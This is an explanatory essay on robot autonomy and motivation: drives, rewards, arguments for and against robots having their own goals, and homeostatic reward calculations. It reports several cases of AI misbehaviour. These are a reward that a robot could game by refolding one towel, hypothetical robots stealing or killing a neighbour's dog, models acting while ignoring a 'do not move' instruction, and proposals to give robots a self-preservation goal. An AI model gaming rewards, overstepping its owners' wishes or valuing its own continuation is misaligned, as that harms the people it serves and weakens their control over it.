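# Should autonomous robots have motivations of their own?

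## What it means for a robot to be autonomous and to have motivations

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and decides what to do without a person steering it from moment to moment. Self-driving cars, delivery robots and some drones already do this, and companies are testing humanoid robots that tidy living rooms and make beds. For the most part, people still set the goals, as when a passenger gives a car an address or a householder asks a robot to fold towels. Roboticists and theorists of artificial agents disagree about whether people should continue to do so. Some hold that a robot is not intelligently autonomous until it can judge for itself which objects and activities matter at the moment, and that this requires motivations of its own. Others think people should set the goals and robots should only carry them out. They disagree partly because they use "autonomy" and "motivation"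 to mean different things.

### Automatic and autonomous machines

*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes autonomous machines from merely automated ones. Its example of an automated machine is a driverless underground train, which may respond differently to different inputs, but always as strict rules prescribe. An autonomous robot, on this account, makes its own decisions and usually learns, so its behaviour can change in ways its designers did not specify.

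*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, defines robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive an environment and act in pursuit of objectives without direct guidance from outside, particularly from human operators. The textbook considers the robot's surroundings as well as the machine itself. A welding robot in a factory corrects its movements by feedback, so nobody has specified its exact motor commands, but engineers have arranged the whole workplace around it and prepared responses to the variations they expect. An autonomous robot has to manage with much weaker assumptions about where things are and what will happen next. The textbook describes how it works as a loop of seeing, thinking and acting: sensors collect data, the robot uses the data to estimate its situation and selects a behaviour, the motors carry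 it out, and the result changes what the sensors detect next.

That definition leaves open where the objectives come from, so a delivery robot has objectives in the textbook's sense even if a dispatcher chose all of them.

### Autonomy in execution and autonomy in goals

In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe set out to separate two ideas of autonomy that were already competing in the study of artificial agents. The first is independence, the extent to which an agent can achieve its goals without anyone intervening. It comes in degrees; an employer, for example, grants a new employee more of it as trust grows. We can call this autonomy in execution. The second is the ability to generate one's own goals, which Luck and colleagues treat as all or nothing. This is autonomy in goals, also called generative or motivational autonomy in the literature.

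A robot can have a great deal of autonomy in how it carries out a task and none in choosing its goals. A delivery robot, for example, may find its own way round roadworks, but the customer's order fixes its destination. Conversely, an agent that decides unprompted to dust the top shelf has set its own goal, even if it has to ask somebody for a ladder. Luck and colleagues argue that an agent can depend on others and still be autonomous.

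Under their classification, anything that serves a goal is an agent, even a knife while somebody is cutting a steak with it. A robot that rivets panels onto an aircraft is an agent in the same minimal sense. Adding motivations such as hunger and achievement would make it an autonomous agent, but might not improve its riveting. The classification is a definition, so it cannot show by itself that motivations make a robot more capable.

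Van Lier and colleagues prefer to treat autonomy as a scale. A robot at the lower end achieves an assigned task and finds the best way to do so. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to maximise a signal defined by a developer or user, produces robots of this sort. A robot further up the scale also chooses sub-goals. If told to clear the kitchen, it might decide to learn to open the dishwasher. Its designers still give it general rules for choosing, but those rules constrain only the form of its behaviour and leave open which sub-goals it will pursue.

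Van Lier and colleagues place open-ended learning at the top of the scale. Here a robot has no particular job except to learn as much as it can, throughout its life, about interacting with a changing world. Signals of novelty, surprise or growing skill lead it to new goals, which it then practises. Van Lier and colleagues consider this remote from what applied robotics usually requires, because most customers want a robot for something specific, but they see a use for the techniques where a task is vague or the surroundings are unfamiliar.

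Setting final goals is beyond even that level, and in a footnote they leave it aside as a characteristic of "human or full autonomy." On this view, the people who made a robot curious still gave it its final goal. Luck and colleagues would call the same robot autonomous without qualification, because in their scheme motivations may be innate and a designer may install them. So a robot can have "motivations of its own" without having invented them. The phrase refers to where the robot's goals come from while it is running, regardless of who put that source there.

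### Motivations, needs, drives and goals

A motivation is a lasting source of goals inside the robot that does not derive from any further goal. Luck and colleagues give the example of greed, which does not describe a state of the world to bring about but can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. For a household robot, a liking for order would be a motivation, and a clear table tonight would be one of the goals it produces. Some authors also argue that every chain of goals has to end in a motivation.

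A goal is a specific state of a specific environment that the robot tries to bring about. A purpose is what designers or users want from the robot wherever it is working. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a robot that sorts fruit. In one home the goal may be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case; in another, it may be apples in a pot and pears on a plate. The user's purpose in both homes is sorted fruit. The paper uses the term "mission" for the internal version of a user's purpose that the robot learns.

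A robot's needs are conditions that its designer has built it to maintain from the start. The standard example is a sufficiently charged battery. Needs can also concern information, as when a fruit-sorting robot needs enough pictures of fruit to train its own recognition system. Baldassarre and colleagues remark that a need is generally a designer's purpose hardwired into the robot.

A drive is a number that measures how far a need or a mission is from being met. Human hunger works roughly this way, rising with the hours since the last meal and falling with food. In *From Language to Drives*, Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) require that a drive reach zero only when the robot has fulfilled the mission and that it grow smoothly as the situation gets further from the desired one. One of their missions is to have a red apple on the right-hand side of a table, where the apple's position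 *x* is greater than 0.5. The drive is max(0, 0.5 − *x*). With the apple at 0.2 the drive is 0.3, and it shrinks as the apple moves right, reaching zero at the halfway line. A drive for battery charge can take the same form. If the designer wants at least 80% charge, a battery at 30% gives a drive of 50 percentage points.

Rewards are also numbers, and people easily confuse them with drives. A reward is a score that a learning robot receives for what it has just done, and learning shifts its behaviour towards whatever scores well. A developer might award one point for each folded towel. The score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, and a robot could score highly by repeatedly unfolding and refolding the same towel. When the reward comes from the robot's own learning or experience, researchers call this intrinsic motivation. For example, a robot could earn a reward for novelty by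 opening a cupboard it has never seen inside.

A robot with several needs and missions has to choose which to act on, like a person who comes home both hungry and exhausted. The technical term for this choice is arbitration.

From the outside, it can be hard to tell whether a robot chose an action, followed a script, or was teleoperated. A script is a sequence of actions fixed in advance that runs regardless of its results. An old washing machine, for example, will rinse and spin an empty drum. Teleoperation is control by a person at a distance, as with a radio-controlled toy car. Home robots can use it too. Buyers of NEO, a household robot from the company 1X, can schedule remote expert supervision for unfamiliar or complicated chores, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*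 (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of its latest robot models, says that most robots still rely on scripts or remote control for narrow, repetitive work.

### How robots take instructions in 2026

The newer alternative is usually a vision-language-action model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys the field and describes the basic approach. The model takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and, if the robot has arms, readings from its joints. It outputs motor commands, typically in short sequences. Engineers start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it further on examples of robots at work, many of them recorded while people operated the robots remotely. Most of these models keep no record of what they saw earlier.

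Robots often use one model to plan and another to move the limbs. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) likens the planning model in Google DeepMind's system to a high-level brain. When asked to put a watering can into a bin on the bottom shelf, the planning model breaks the request into steps, hands each movement to the other model and checks progress on video. Hansen and Xu also report that it halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes work once the area is clear. It is then responding to something the instruction didn't mention, though engineers train and test it to give priority to people nearby.

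General-purpose language models have begun to control robots as well. Kadam and Parsa point to two of Google's Gemini 4 models, released in October and November 2026, that plan a task and then write and run the code that controls the robot's arms. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a competition on simulated chores, uses an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 14 of the tasks. The agent could solve some that the team's own trained model could not.

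These systems have quickly become more capable in real homes. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes trials in which humanoids from the company Figure collected toys into a basket, folded towels and made beds in homes they had never entered. They completed the whole task 56% of the time. Figure had assigned the chores, however, and Patel and Chernova (2026) observe in *Robots That Take Initiative* that most current approaches assume that a person tells the robot what to do.

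A model that controls a robot may act even when it has no instruction. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six trained models in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible, keeping the starting positions the same and changing only the instruction. When the instruction was left empty, all six models moved the arm in every trial, and five of them completed one of the kitchen's tasks in between 30.5% and 94% of trials. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" did not stop any of them. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which pair every input with a demonstrated action and so include no case where the right response is to stay still. The software around the model, or the person who switches it on, therefore has to make the robot wait.

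Their result also shows why moving without an instruction is poor evidence that a robot sets its own goals. They cite an earlier experiment in which a model turned on the stove when given gibberish or no words at all. Training had left it with this default habit, but it had no standard by which a lit stove was better than an unlit one.

A few research systems are designed to act unprompted. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026), one model predicts which task would help, using a memory of how a particular person has acted over several days, and a vision-language-action model carries it out. Patel and Chernova call this unprompted assistance and rank it above two easier cases. A reactive robot starts with both the person's goal and the person's way of pursuing it. A collaborative robot starts with the goal but has to work out how the person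 will pursue it, while an unprompted robot starts without either piece of information.

### An evening without instructions

Suppose a family owns a robot that can do all the chores mentioned so far. One evening, nobody has told it what to do. Its battery is at 30%, there are dishes in the sink, a toy is on the stairs, and a small child is around. What should it do first, and by whose standard?

Most people would say the robot should deal with the toy first. The dishes can wait, and a 30% charge is presumably enough to get to the stairs, though perhaps not to wash up afterwards. But the answer depends heavily on circumstances. If the child is asleep, the toy is a smaller hazard, though an adult could still trip over it in the dark. If the battery is at 2%, the robot might stop halfway up the stairs and become an obstacle itself. The toy is the same in each case, but its present importance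 differs. Present importance is how much an object or activity matters now, given the robot's state, the situation and some standard of what is good.

Sensors can detect the battery level and the toy but not the standard, which could come from several places. In Luck and colleagues' scheme, the robot might have a motivation of safety, which would produce the goal of clearing the stairs. Baldassarre and colleagues would trace the same goal to a purpose, either the designer's wish that nobody get hurt or a wish of the parents that the robot had learned as a mission. Patel and Chernova assume that a robot gets no value of its own from a finished task. For them, the value of clearing the stairs is how much better off the family is than if the robot had been absent that evening. If a parent was about to pick up the toy anyway, the robot has only saved that parent a little effort.

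All three could send the robot to the stairs first, but they differ more over the battery. A robot with a built-in need for charge has a reason to go to its charger even if nobody will want anything from it that evening. Under Patel and Chernova's approach, charging is worth doing only because the family may want help later.

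## The case for giving robots motivations of their own

Researchers have offered four arguments for giving robots motivations of their own, such as a reason to recharge that is independent of their owners' chores. The first is that no one can list in advance every goal a robot will need. The second is that goals serve other goals, and this chain has to stop somewhere. The third concerns what it means for an object to matter to anything. The fourth is that nothing can matter to a machine that has nothing to lose. People often conflate these arguments, but they have different premises, and the fourth has led some of its proponents to give up on machines altogether.

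### Goals that nobody listed

Rolf and Crook observe in *What if* that designers fix nearly all robots' goals in advance. They argue that this becomes impractical as robots move into more complex surroundings, because nobody can write down goals for every circumstance a robot will meet. To behave intelligently in unforeseen circumstances, a robot has to be able to create new goals itself.

The first premise is plausible but hard to demonstrate. Rolf and Crook acknowledge this difficulty for the ethical rules such a robot would need, since describing a case that the designers could not have foreseen requires foreseeing it. The same difficulty applies to goals. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) mention a more general reason to accept the premise. The big world hypothesis is that the world is so much larger than any agent in it that it never stops changing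 from the agent's point of view.

Rolf and Crook describe two ways a robot could acquire a new goal. In one example, an owner asks a household robot to fetch cash from a machine at the bank. The robot was built for indoor work, so it needs new goals for crossing roads, queueing and getting the money home. It might also lack any concept of property, since at home it takes whatever its owner wants. If the cash machine didn't work, it might see nothing wrong with stealing. In the other example, the robot notices that a visitor is hungry and decides to bake a cake without being asked.

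The trip to the bank gives little support for giving robots their own motivations, because every new goal in it serves an instruction, and planning software already divides instructions into steps. The cake is a better case, because Rolf and Crook suggest that the robot would predict how valuable various future states would be, including states it has never experienced, and adopt a promising one as its goal. Their proposed robot calculates value from what they call egocentric motivators, such as keeping itself running, and social ones, such as empathy, obedience and a need for acceptance. But in their example the robot bakes because cakes make the owner happy, and a robot whose values consisted only of the family's preferences could reach the same decision.

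The argument supports replacing a list of goals with a general standard for judging new situations, but it leaves open whose standard that should be. Rolf and Crook say explicitly that they are not arguing for building such machines, and several of their examples go badly. One robot cooks beef burgers for a visitor who turns out to be vegetarian. Another sees that its owner is annoyed by a neighbour's barking dog and silences the dog, perhaps by killing it.

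Connell (2018), in *Extensible Grounding of Speech for Robot Instruction*, makes a more practical case for initiative. He had built Eli, a robot for helping elderly people that follows spoken commands and learns new words, but he felt that something was missing. He writes that the most valuable assistants anticipate needs and look for answers without being told. He wanted to give computers a similar ability, "not necessarily to make them autonomous, but to make them more useful."

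Connell sketched a mechanism for this. When something interesting happens, the robot stores the situation, the event and what it was doing at the time. His example is a person walking beside a pond who hears a frog splash into the water. At the next pond, the person remembers the splash and, if splashes are still interesting, wants another one and tends to walk along the shore. The desire can also spread. Someone who has learned that dropping a rock into a pond also makes a splash will become interested in rocks.

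A robot could act before anyone asks, as long as it has some way to identify interesting events. In the frog example, that is a built-in response to sudden noises. For an assistant, it could be a forecast of what the owner will want next. One of Eli's demonstrations shows how much a machine can do without motivation. When a user asked for aspirin, a supervising program found an intolerance in the user's records and refused, warning that aspirin would hurt the user's stomach. The program had the judgement Connell wanted in an assistant but not the initiative, because it acted only after a request.

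### Where a chain of goals ends

The argument from regress is older and more abstract. Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, give the example of a table that holds up a computer, which is an agent on their broad definition. The table serves the goal of the person who put the computer there, and that person may in turn be working towards somebody else's goal. The chain cannot go back forever, so it must start with an agent whose goals come from motivations, which serve no further goal.

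In their design, each of the agent's motivations has a strength, which may be fixed or may vary, as hunger does. The agent keeps a store of known goals, estimates how well each possible set of them would satisfy its motivations, and adopts the set that would satisfy them best. It abandons goals on the same basis.

The argument shows that wherever something serves a purpose, some agent has motivations, but every such agent could be human. The table's chain ends in a person, and a delivery robot's presumably ends in a customer who wants dinner. The further claim that autonomous robots have motivations depends on Luck and d'Inverno's definition of autonomy, which readers can reject.

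The regress also does not support the argument from open environments. In Luck and d'Inverno's formal model, an agent can adopt only goals that are already in its store. An agent could therefore be fully autonomous in their sense while choosing from the kind of fixed list that Rolf and Crook consider unworkable.

Flexibility is another reason Luck and d'Inverno want agents to have motivations. An agent does not always respond to the same stimulus in the same way, and if nothing outside it has changed, the difference must come from inside. They attribute that difference to motivations. For example, a robot might roll past its charger in the morning with a nearly full battery and stop there in the evening with a nearly empty one. They cite the computer scientist David Waltz, who wanted robots to have innate drives to guide them from moment to moment and compared maintaining battery power to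 hunger. The robot's internal state does have to affect what it does, but a single rule that sends it to the charger when its battery falls below 20% would produce the same behavior, and few people would call that rule a motivation.

### What it takes for an object to matter

Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) argue in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* that an event is important to someone if it helps or hinders that person's goals. How important it is also depends on what the person can do and how their surroundings work. A system that could always achieve everything it wanted would have no concerns, because nothing could get in its way. They add that the system must recognise these relations itself, since otherwise the importance exists only in the mind of an observer. They conclude that a system for which things matter must see itself as having goals and facing limits.

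Whether something is an obstacle depends on the robot's limits. The toy on the family's stairs is an obstacle to a legged robot that has to get upstairs, but it's irrelevant to a small drone with the same errand, because the drone can fly over it.

Botelho and colleagues wrote software to show that a program could meet their conditions. The program starts with no notion of having goals and learns by observing its own behaviour. It observes facts, such as one object being on top of another, and the actions that led from each state to the next. It uses these observations to work out which conditions its behaviour seems to be aimed at, what each action requires and changes, and which conditions have to come before others. It can then explain an action by what the action achieved, or explain why an earlier fact turned out to be useful.

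Botelho and colleagues call the result "cold" meaning. The program has at most the information that the children are in the room, without the feeling a parent would also have on noticing them. They leave that feeling to future research. They also answer critics who say that only living things can have motives because only living things need to survive. They point out that a bacterium, like a program, does only what its state and the forces acting on it determine. If meaning could eventually arise from organisms like that, they see no reason in principle why it couldn't arise in programs.

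This argument has the most convincing premises of the four. It is hard to see how a toy could matter if it made no difference to anything that anyone wanted. But Botelho and colleagues set a low bar for having goals. Their program only has to interpret its behaviour as if it were directed at goals, whether or not goals produce that behaviour. In the simplest version, recognising what is important need not change what the system does. A household robot of that sort could understand that the toy was in its way and never pick it up. They also describe more sophisticated systems that adopt their goals, meaning that they consistently act on them.

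Botelho and colleagues also chose to study importance to the system itself. A vet can tell that a limp matters to a dog without sharing any of the dog's goals, and a robot might likewise judge what matters to a child. Something can be important only to someone with goals, but their account of importance allows that someone to be the child.

### Machines with nothing to lose

Critics of AI have found the argument from vulnerability the most appealing. In her 2018 essay *Robot says*, Margaret Boden recalls a character in a Henry James novella who discovers late in life that no one has ever really mattered to him. She writes that this sets him apart from other people, but not from AI systems, "for which nothing matters."

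In *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, Boden argues that people care about things because they have needs, and that they accept goals only in relation to those needs. Computers have no needs, so they have no real goals, and decisions about things that matter call for human judgement. *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018), a sceptical blog post, quotes at length from the essay she adapted from the lecture. In the essay, Boden imagines a man queueing for a loaf of rye bread. He may be hungry, want to make sandwiches that will impress a guest, or plan to test the loaf for a poisonous fungus. His goal is the same in each case, but he cares about different things. The program AlphaGo, by contrast, felt no satisfaction when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

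AlphaGo slightly weakens the claim that a robot needs something at stake to judge what matters, and not only to care about it. The program won at Go by picking out the few moves that mattered from a great many that didn't, even though it had nothing at stake. But Go has fixed rules and one agreed way to win, and a family home doesn't, so the example may not apply to a robot working in one.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, another longstanding critic of AI, argued that needs have a more specific role. As Rafiee and Sutton summarise him, any situation resembles any other in countless ways, and an agent's goals and needs filter out the irrelevant ones. A hungry person looking round a kitchen sees an apple and a sandwich as the same sort of thing, but someone looking for a paperweight does not. If Dreyfus is right, a robot without needs couldn't tell what was relevant in an unfamiliar room, however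 much it had memorised about rooms. But the goals and needs could also be someone else's. A fruit-sorting robot can treat apples and pears as relevantly different because its owner does, even though the robot needs neither.

Boden's most questionable premise is that computers cannot have needs. In the quoted passages she says that needs belong to living organisms and that it makes no sense to ascribe them to artefacts. *Three rules for any article on AI* objects that she assumes this without explaining why a machine couldn't have needs, and suggests that a machine could need something without wanting it. A robot plainly needs electricity to keep going. Boden could reply that this is the family's need for a working robot, but then her premise depends largely on how she uses the word "need".

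Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio accept that nothing can matter to a robot unless it has something at stake, and they treat giving it a stake as an engineering problem. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they complain that researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals these are. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own overarching goal of preserving itself. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, which keeps conditions such as body temperature within safe limits. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio want robots to sense their own internal state and act to reduce threats to it. They hope soft robotics, which builds machines from pliable materials, will provide suitable bodies. In Science News'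 *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, Damasio told an interviewer that a conscious robot would need "a bit of vulnerability" that present machines lack.

In *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?* (1995), Luc Steels judges a system's intelligence by whether its behaviour helps to maintain the system. On his account, the system becomes more intelligent when it can create and use representations, which need not be statements in a formal language. Luck and d'Inverno also credit him with a version of the distinction between automatic and autonomous machines, by which most robots were merely automatic. *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems* (1995) describes his robots, which were small vehicles made of electronics and Lego, each with about a dozen sensors and two motors. They could recharge themselves by sliding into a charging station.

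Did those vehicles have something to lose? Readers of the philosophy blog Conscious Entities argued over much the same question after a post about Boden's essay. One thought that a robot vacuum cleaner's search for its charger was exactly analogous to hunger. Another replied that the machine was only a clever arrangement of switches, and that a lamp doesn't want to give light when somebody turns it on. At least one real difference from hunger is that an animal that starves is gone for good, while a robot with a flat battery can usually carry on once somebody plugs it in. A soft robot whose body could be permanently damaged would be closer to the animal.

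Rafiee and Sutton separate two questions, whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the criteria come from the system itself. They write from the enactive tradition, which holds that living things perceive the world in terms of what they can do in it and what helps or threatens them. For a program that learns from labelled pictures, the answer to both questions is no, because it relies on people's labels to tell whether its answers are correct. A thermostat-like controller does better on the first question because it continually measures its distance from a target, but somebody else set that target. Reinforcement learning adds an assessment of long-term consequences, but the reward still comes from outside. Intrinsic motivation, such as a reward for learning, reduces this dependence. Even so, Rafiee and Sutton conclude that full autonomy, with standards arising from the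 agent's own organisation, "remains unrealized." They also leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest battery charge, intact hardware and learned competence as candidates.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reject the emphasis on survival and regard staying alive as just a difficult, long-lasting goal. They agree that an intelligent agent needs some way to rank states as better or worse, but they think another sufficiently complex goal would do. Their example is an imaginary software agent that has to earn a certain amount of money online by a deadline. The agent works out what to sell and which methods pay best, but a person has set the goal. They say that even an uncaring program that only does as instructed could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively.

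This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only a struggle for survival can supply a standard. It won't persuade someone who wants autonomy in goals, because Ma and Narayanan classify the ability to create new goals as a feature of human intelligence in particular and leave it out of their definition.

Self-preservation also seems a poor measure of how well a robot does its job. A commenter on Conscious Entities observed that a mine-clearing robot should value finding a mine far above its own existence. Under Steels's definition, the robot's most useful act might count as its least intelligent. Many things also maintain themselves without being intelligent. In *Motivation in Embodied Intelligence*, Starzyk criticises an earlier generation of robots designed around survival by asking whether an amoeba is intelligent. He thinks survival tasks are necessary for intelligence, as its foundation,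 but not sufficient.

### Whose motivation is it?

If an engineer gives the family's robot a need for charge, the obvious objection is that the need still belongs to the engineer, who chose the battery level and wrote the code. Boden holds that we can always explain a computer's goals by pointing to some human's goals. Starzyk attributes a similar view to the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer, that value is in the designer's head and not in the robot's. Starzyk accepts this only for simple machines that react to their surroundings. He wants more capable ones to set their own higher-level goals and learn what these are worth.

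People don't choose their basic motivations either, which is the usual reply to the objection that a robot's motivations come from outside it. A commenter on *Three rules for any article on AI* wrote that no human chose to feel hunger "any more than a Sidewinder missile chose to seek heat." Evolution gave us hunger, and we still call it ours. If motivations that came from outside didn't count as one's own, people would have none either.

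That seems right, but it doesn't establish that a robot's installed motivations are its own. An engineer wants something from the robot and can change its motivations with a software update, whereas evolution had no plans for us that it could revise. A contributor to Edge also contrasts the two, arguing that natural selection left us with drives to win and control, while machines do what their programmers want. So a robot's motivation can be somebody else's aim in a way that hunger can't. "Own" therefore has to mean something other than self-made, and the literature offers at least three possibilities.

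A robot's "own" motivation could mean a non-derivative one, as it does for Luck and d'Inverno: the robot values something for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Human sexual desire evolved because it leads to reproduction, but people who use contraception want sex for its own sake. In the same way, a designer might install a liking for order because customers enjoy tidy homes, and the robot might then tidy whether or not anyone enjoyed the result. This is a strange thing to aim for in a product, but it can also happen by accident. Luck and d'Inverno report a remark by the philosopher Aaron Sloman that a sub-goal sometimes comes to be valued as an end because the reason for it has been lost. A robot told to keep the stairs clear while a child was small might lose its record of the reason and go on clearing them after the child has left for university, and by this definition it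 would then have a motivation of its own.

A motivation could instead be the robot's own if the robot recognises it, which is the sense Botelho and colleagues need. A robot would qualify if it could represent its need for charge and see that the stairs were a problem because of that need, but a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger automatically would not. This standard is more demanding in one respect, but it doesn't depend on where the need came from, so the robot could equally recognise that its goals were the family's.

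A robot's motivations could also be called its own if it can revise them in response to experience. In Rolf and Crook's design, for example, the people around the robot gradually shape its social motivators, much as they shape a child's. This would free the robot from some of its designers' preferences but make it more dependent on those people. Rolf and Crook acknowledge the danger by citing Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which social pressure led ordinary people to act unethically.

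The robot also needs a standard for revising its motivations. If it decides that it has been too fond of order, it must be judging by something else, perhaps its owner's reactions or the time that tidying takes. It could revise that standard too, but only by relying on another. At some point the robot, like a person, will be using a standard that it didn't choose.

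## How a robot can calculate what matters at the moment

A robot that has a standard of what is good still needs a way to use it to decide what to do next. The family's robot has a battery at 30%, dishes in the sink and a toy on the stairs, and it can do only one thing at a time. Designs from the 1990s to 2026 follow roughly the same steps. The robot measures the condition of everything it looks after, works out how far each falls short of a target, considers what it could do from where it is, and picks an activity. It then has to stay with that activity long enough to make progress, but drop it if something urgent comes up. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the trouble comes from the numbers that people have to supply.

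### From a shortfall to a reward

A battery gauge measures the robot's charge directly. Tidiness is harder to measure because the designer has to decide what to count. It could be the share of the family's belongings that are in their usual places, so 0.4 would mean 40% are. If the target is 1 for both, a robot with a charge of 0.8 in a house with a tidiness of 0.4 has shortfalls of 0.2 in charge and 0.6 in tidiness.

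Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a way to combine such shortfalls into one number. They wanted to explain how animals learn to keep conditions such as blood glucose and body temperature near their ideal levels. They picture the animal's internal state as a point in a space with one dimension for each condition, and the ideal state as another point in the same space. The drive is the distance between the two points. The drives described earlier each measured a single need or mission, whereas this one covers all of them together. The reward for an act is the amount by which the act reduces the drive. For the household robot, that gives:

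drive = √[(1 − charge)² + (1 − tidiness)²]

reward = drive before the act − drive after the act

Suppose a spell of charging or tidying adds 0.2 to the robot's charge or tidiness, respectively. With a charge of 0.8 and a tidiness of 0.4, the drive is √(0.2² + 0.6²), or 0.632. Charging would remove the smaller shortfall and lower the drive to 0.600, for a reward of 0.03. Tidying would cut the larger shortfall to 0.4 and lower the drive to 0.447, for a reward of 0.19, so the robot should tidy. With a charge of 0.3 and a tidiness of 0.8, the rewards swap and the robot should charge.

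| Charge | Tidiness | Drive | Reward for charging | Reward for tidying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The house is equally untidy in the top and bottom rows, but tidying it earns 0.19 with a good battery and only 0.12 with a poor one. Keramati and Gutkin intended their model to work this way. An outcome is worth more when the need it serves is further from its target, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, add that an outcome is worth less when an unrelated need is pressing, and that researchers have observed this competition between needs in real behaviour.

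Both effects depend on squaring the shortfalls. If the robot added them up without squaring them, charging and tidying would each earn 0.2 in every row of the table, and it would have no reason to prefer either. Keramati and Gutkin leave the exponents open so that modellers can fit them to behaviour. Setting both to 2, as here, gives ordinary Euclidean distance.

Overshooting a target increases the drive, so an animal that has already eaten too much gets a negative reward from more food. But many robot parts have no single ideal level. A motor, for example, may run equally well across a wide range of temperatures. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026), a review of how machines could regulate their internal states, therefore gives each variable a preferred range and penalises departures from it. The penalty can differ above and below the range, since an overheated motor is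 usually worse than a cold one.

A designer could also reward the robot at every moment for being close to its targets, whether or not it had just got closer. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (2021), Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues compared several ways of defining the reward and found that rewarding the change in drive worked best.

The formula treats charge, which the robot needs to run, the same way as tidiness, which the family wants but the robot can run without. A designer could also include the owner's room temperature or the level of the cat's food bowl. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, applied the idea to simulated agents that each learn to maintain their own well-being. They gave the agents access to their partners' internal states, so that one agent's shortfall could affect what another did. The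 possibility of acting on others' needs matters for whether a robot needs motivations of its own at all.

### Planning beyond the next step

A robot that always took the largest immediate reward might never walk to the charger, because the walk uses up battery and makes its situation slightly worse at first. Reinforcement learning deals with this by adding up future rewards and counting later ones for less. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% of its value, and a reward two steps later for 81%.

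Keramati and Gutkin proved that, as long as γ is below 1, the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the internal state closest to its targets over time. The reasoning is short. Let D₀ be the drive now, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. The total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

and collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

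The robot can't change D₀, its starting drive, so it can raise the total only by keeping the later drives small. If γ were exactly 1, the drives in between would cancel, leaving the first drive minus the last. A robot that let its battery run almost flat every afternoon and recharged by midnight would then score the same as one that stayed charged all day.

Looking ahead also lets an animal or robot respond to a shortfall before it occurs. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same distinctive cue. Their temperature dropped on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Their bodies had evidently learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents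 that learned from reductions in drive came to do the same. A household robot could similarly learn to charge at five if the family always cooks at six.

Sometimes the best route to a target leads away from it at first. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin give the example of fever, which pushes body temperature further from its usual level but helps to fight an infection. Similarly, a robot that empties a cupboard to reorganise it makes the kitchen less tidy for a while. If it judged each step separately, it would never start the job.

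### Importance and urgency

The drive formula doesn't account for deadlines. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) distinguishes a goal's importance from its urgency, while the formula combines them. The importance of a goal is how desirable it is, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A means can be much less important than its end if there are other ways to achieve that end. For example, fetching a torch to light the stairs matters little if the light switch works.

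Urgency concerns time, and Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish several forms of it. Terminal urgency is how much time remains before it is too late to act. At a quarter to five, somebody who wants to catch the five o'clock train has fifteen minutes. Gradual urgency is how much is lost through delay, as when a student loses five points for each day a paper is late. Urgency doesn't have to increase steadily. For example, there are good and bad seasons for planting seeds. Some delays only raise the chance that something will go wrong. The longer a bicycle stands unlocked, the more likely somebody is to steal it, but the loss if it is stolen stays the same.

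The family's evening includes most of these kinds of urgency. The battery has terminal urgency, because the robot will eventually have too little charge to reach its charger. The dishes have gradual urgency, because food dries on and becomes harder to remove. The toy is like the bicycle. It is no more dangerous at nine o'clock than at eight, but every minute it stays there is another chance for someone to step on it, even if the dishes have been waiting since lunch. A robot using the drive formula would get this right only if its designer had included the likelihood of a fall when measuring the hazard on the stairs.

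Beaudoin and Sloman also want an agent to consider how much time and other resources a goal would take. They define an opportunity as a situation that reduces this amount. A robot that is already carrying laundry upstairs can pick up the toy with almost no extra effort, so it could reasonably do that before a more important job on the other side of the house.

### Limited attention and interruptions

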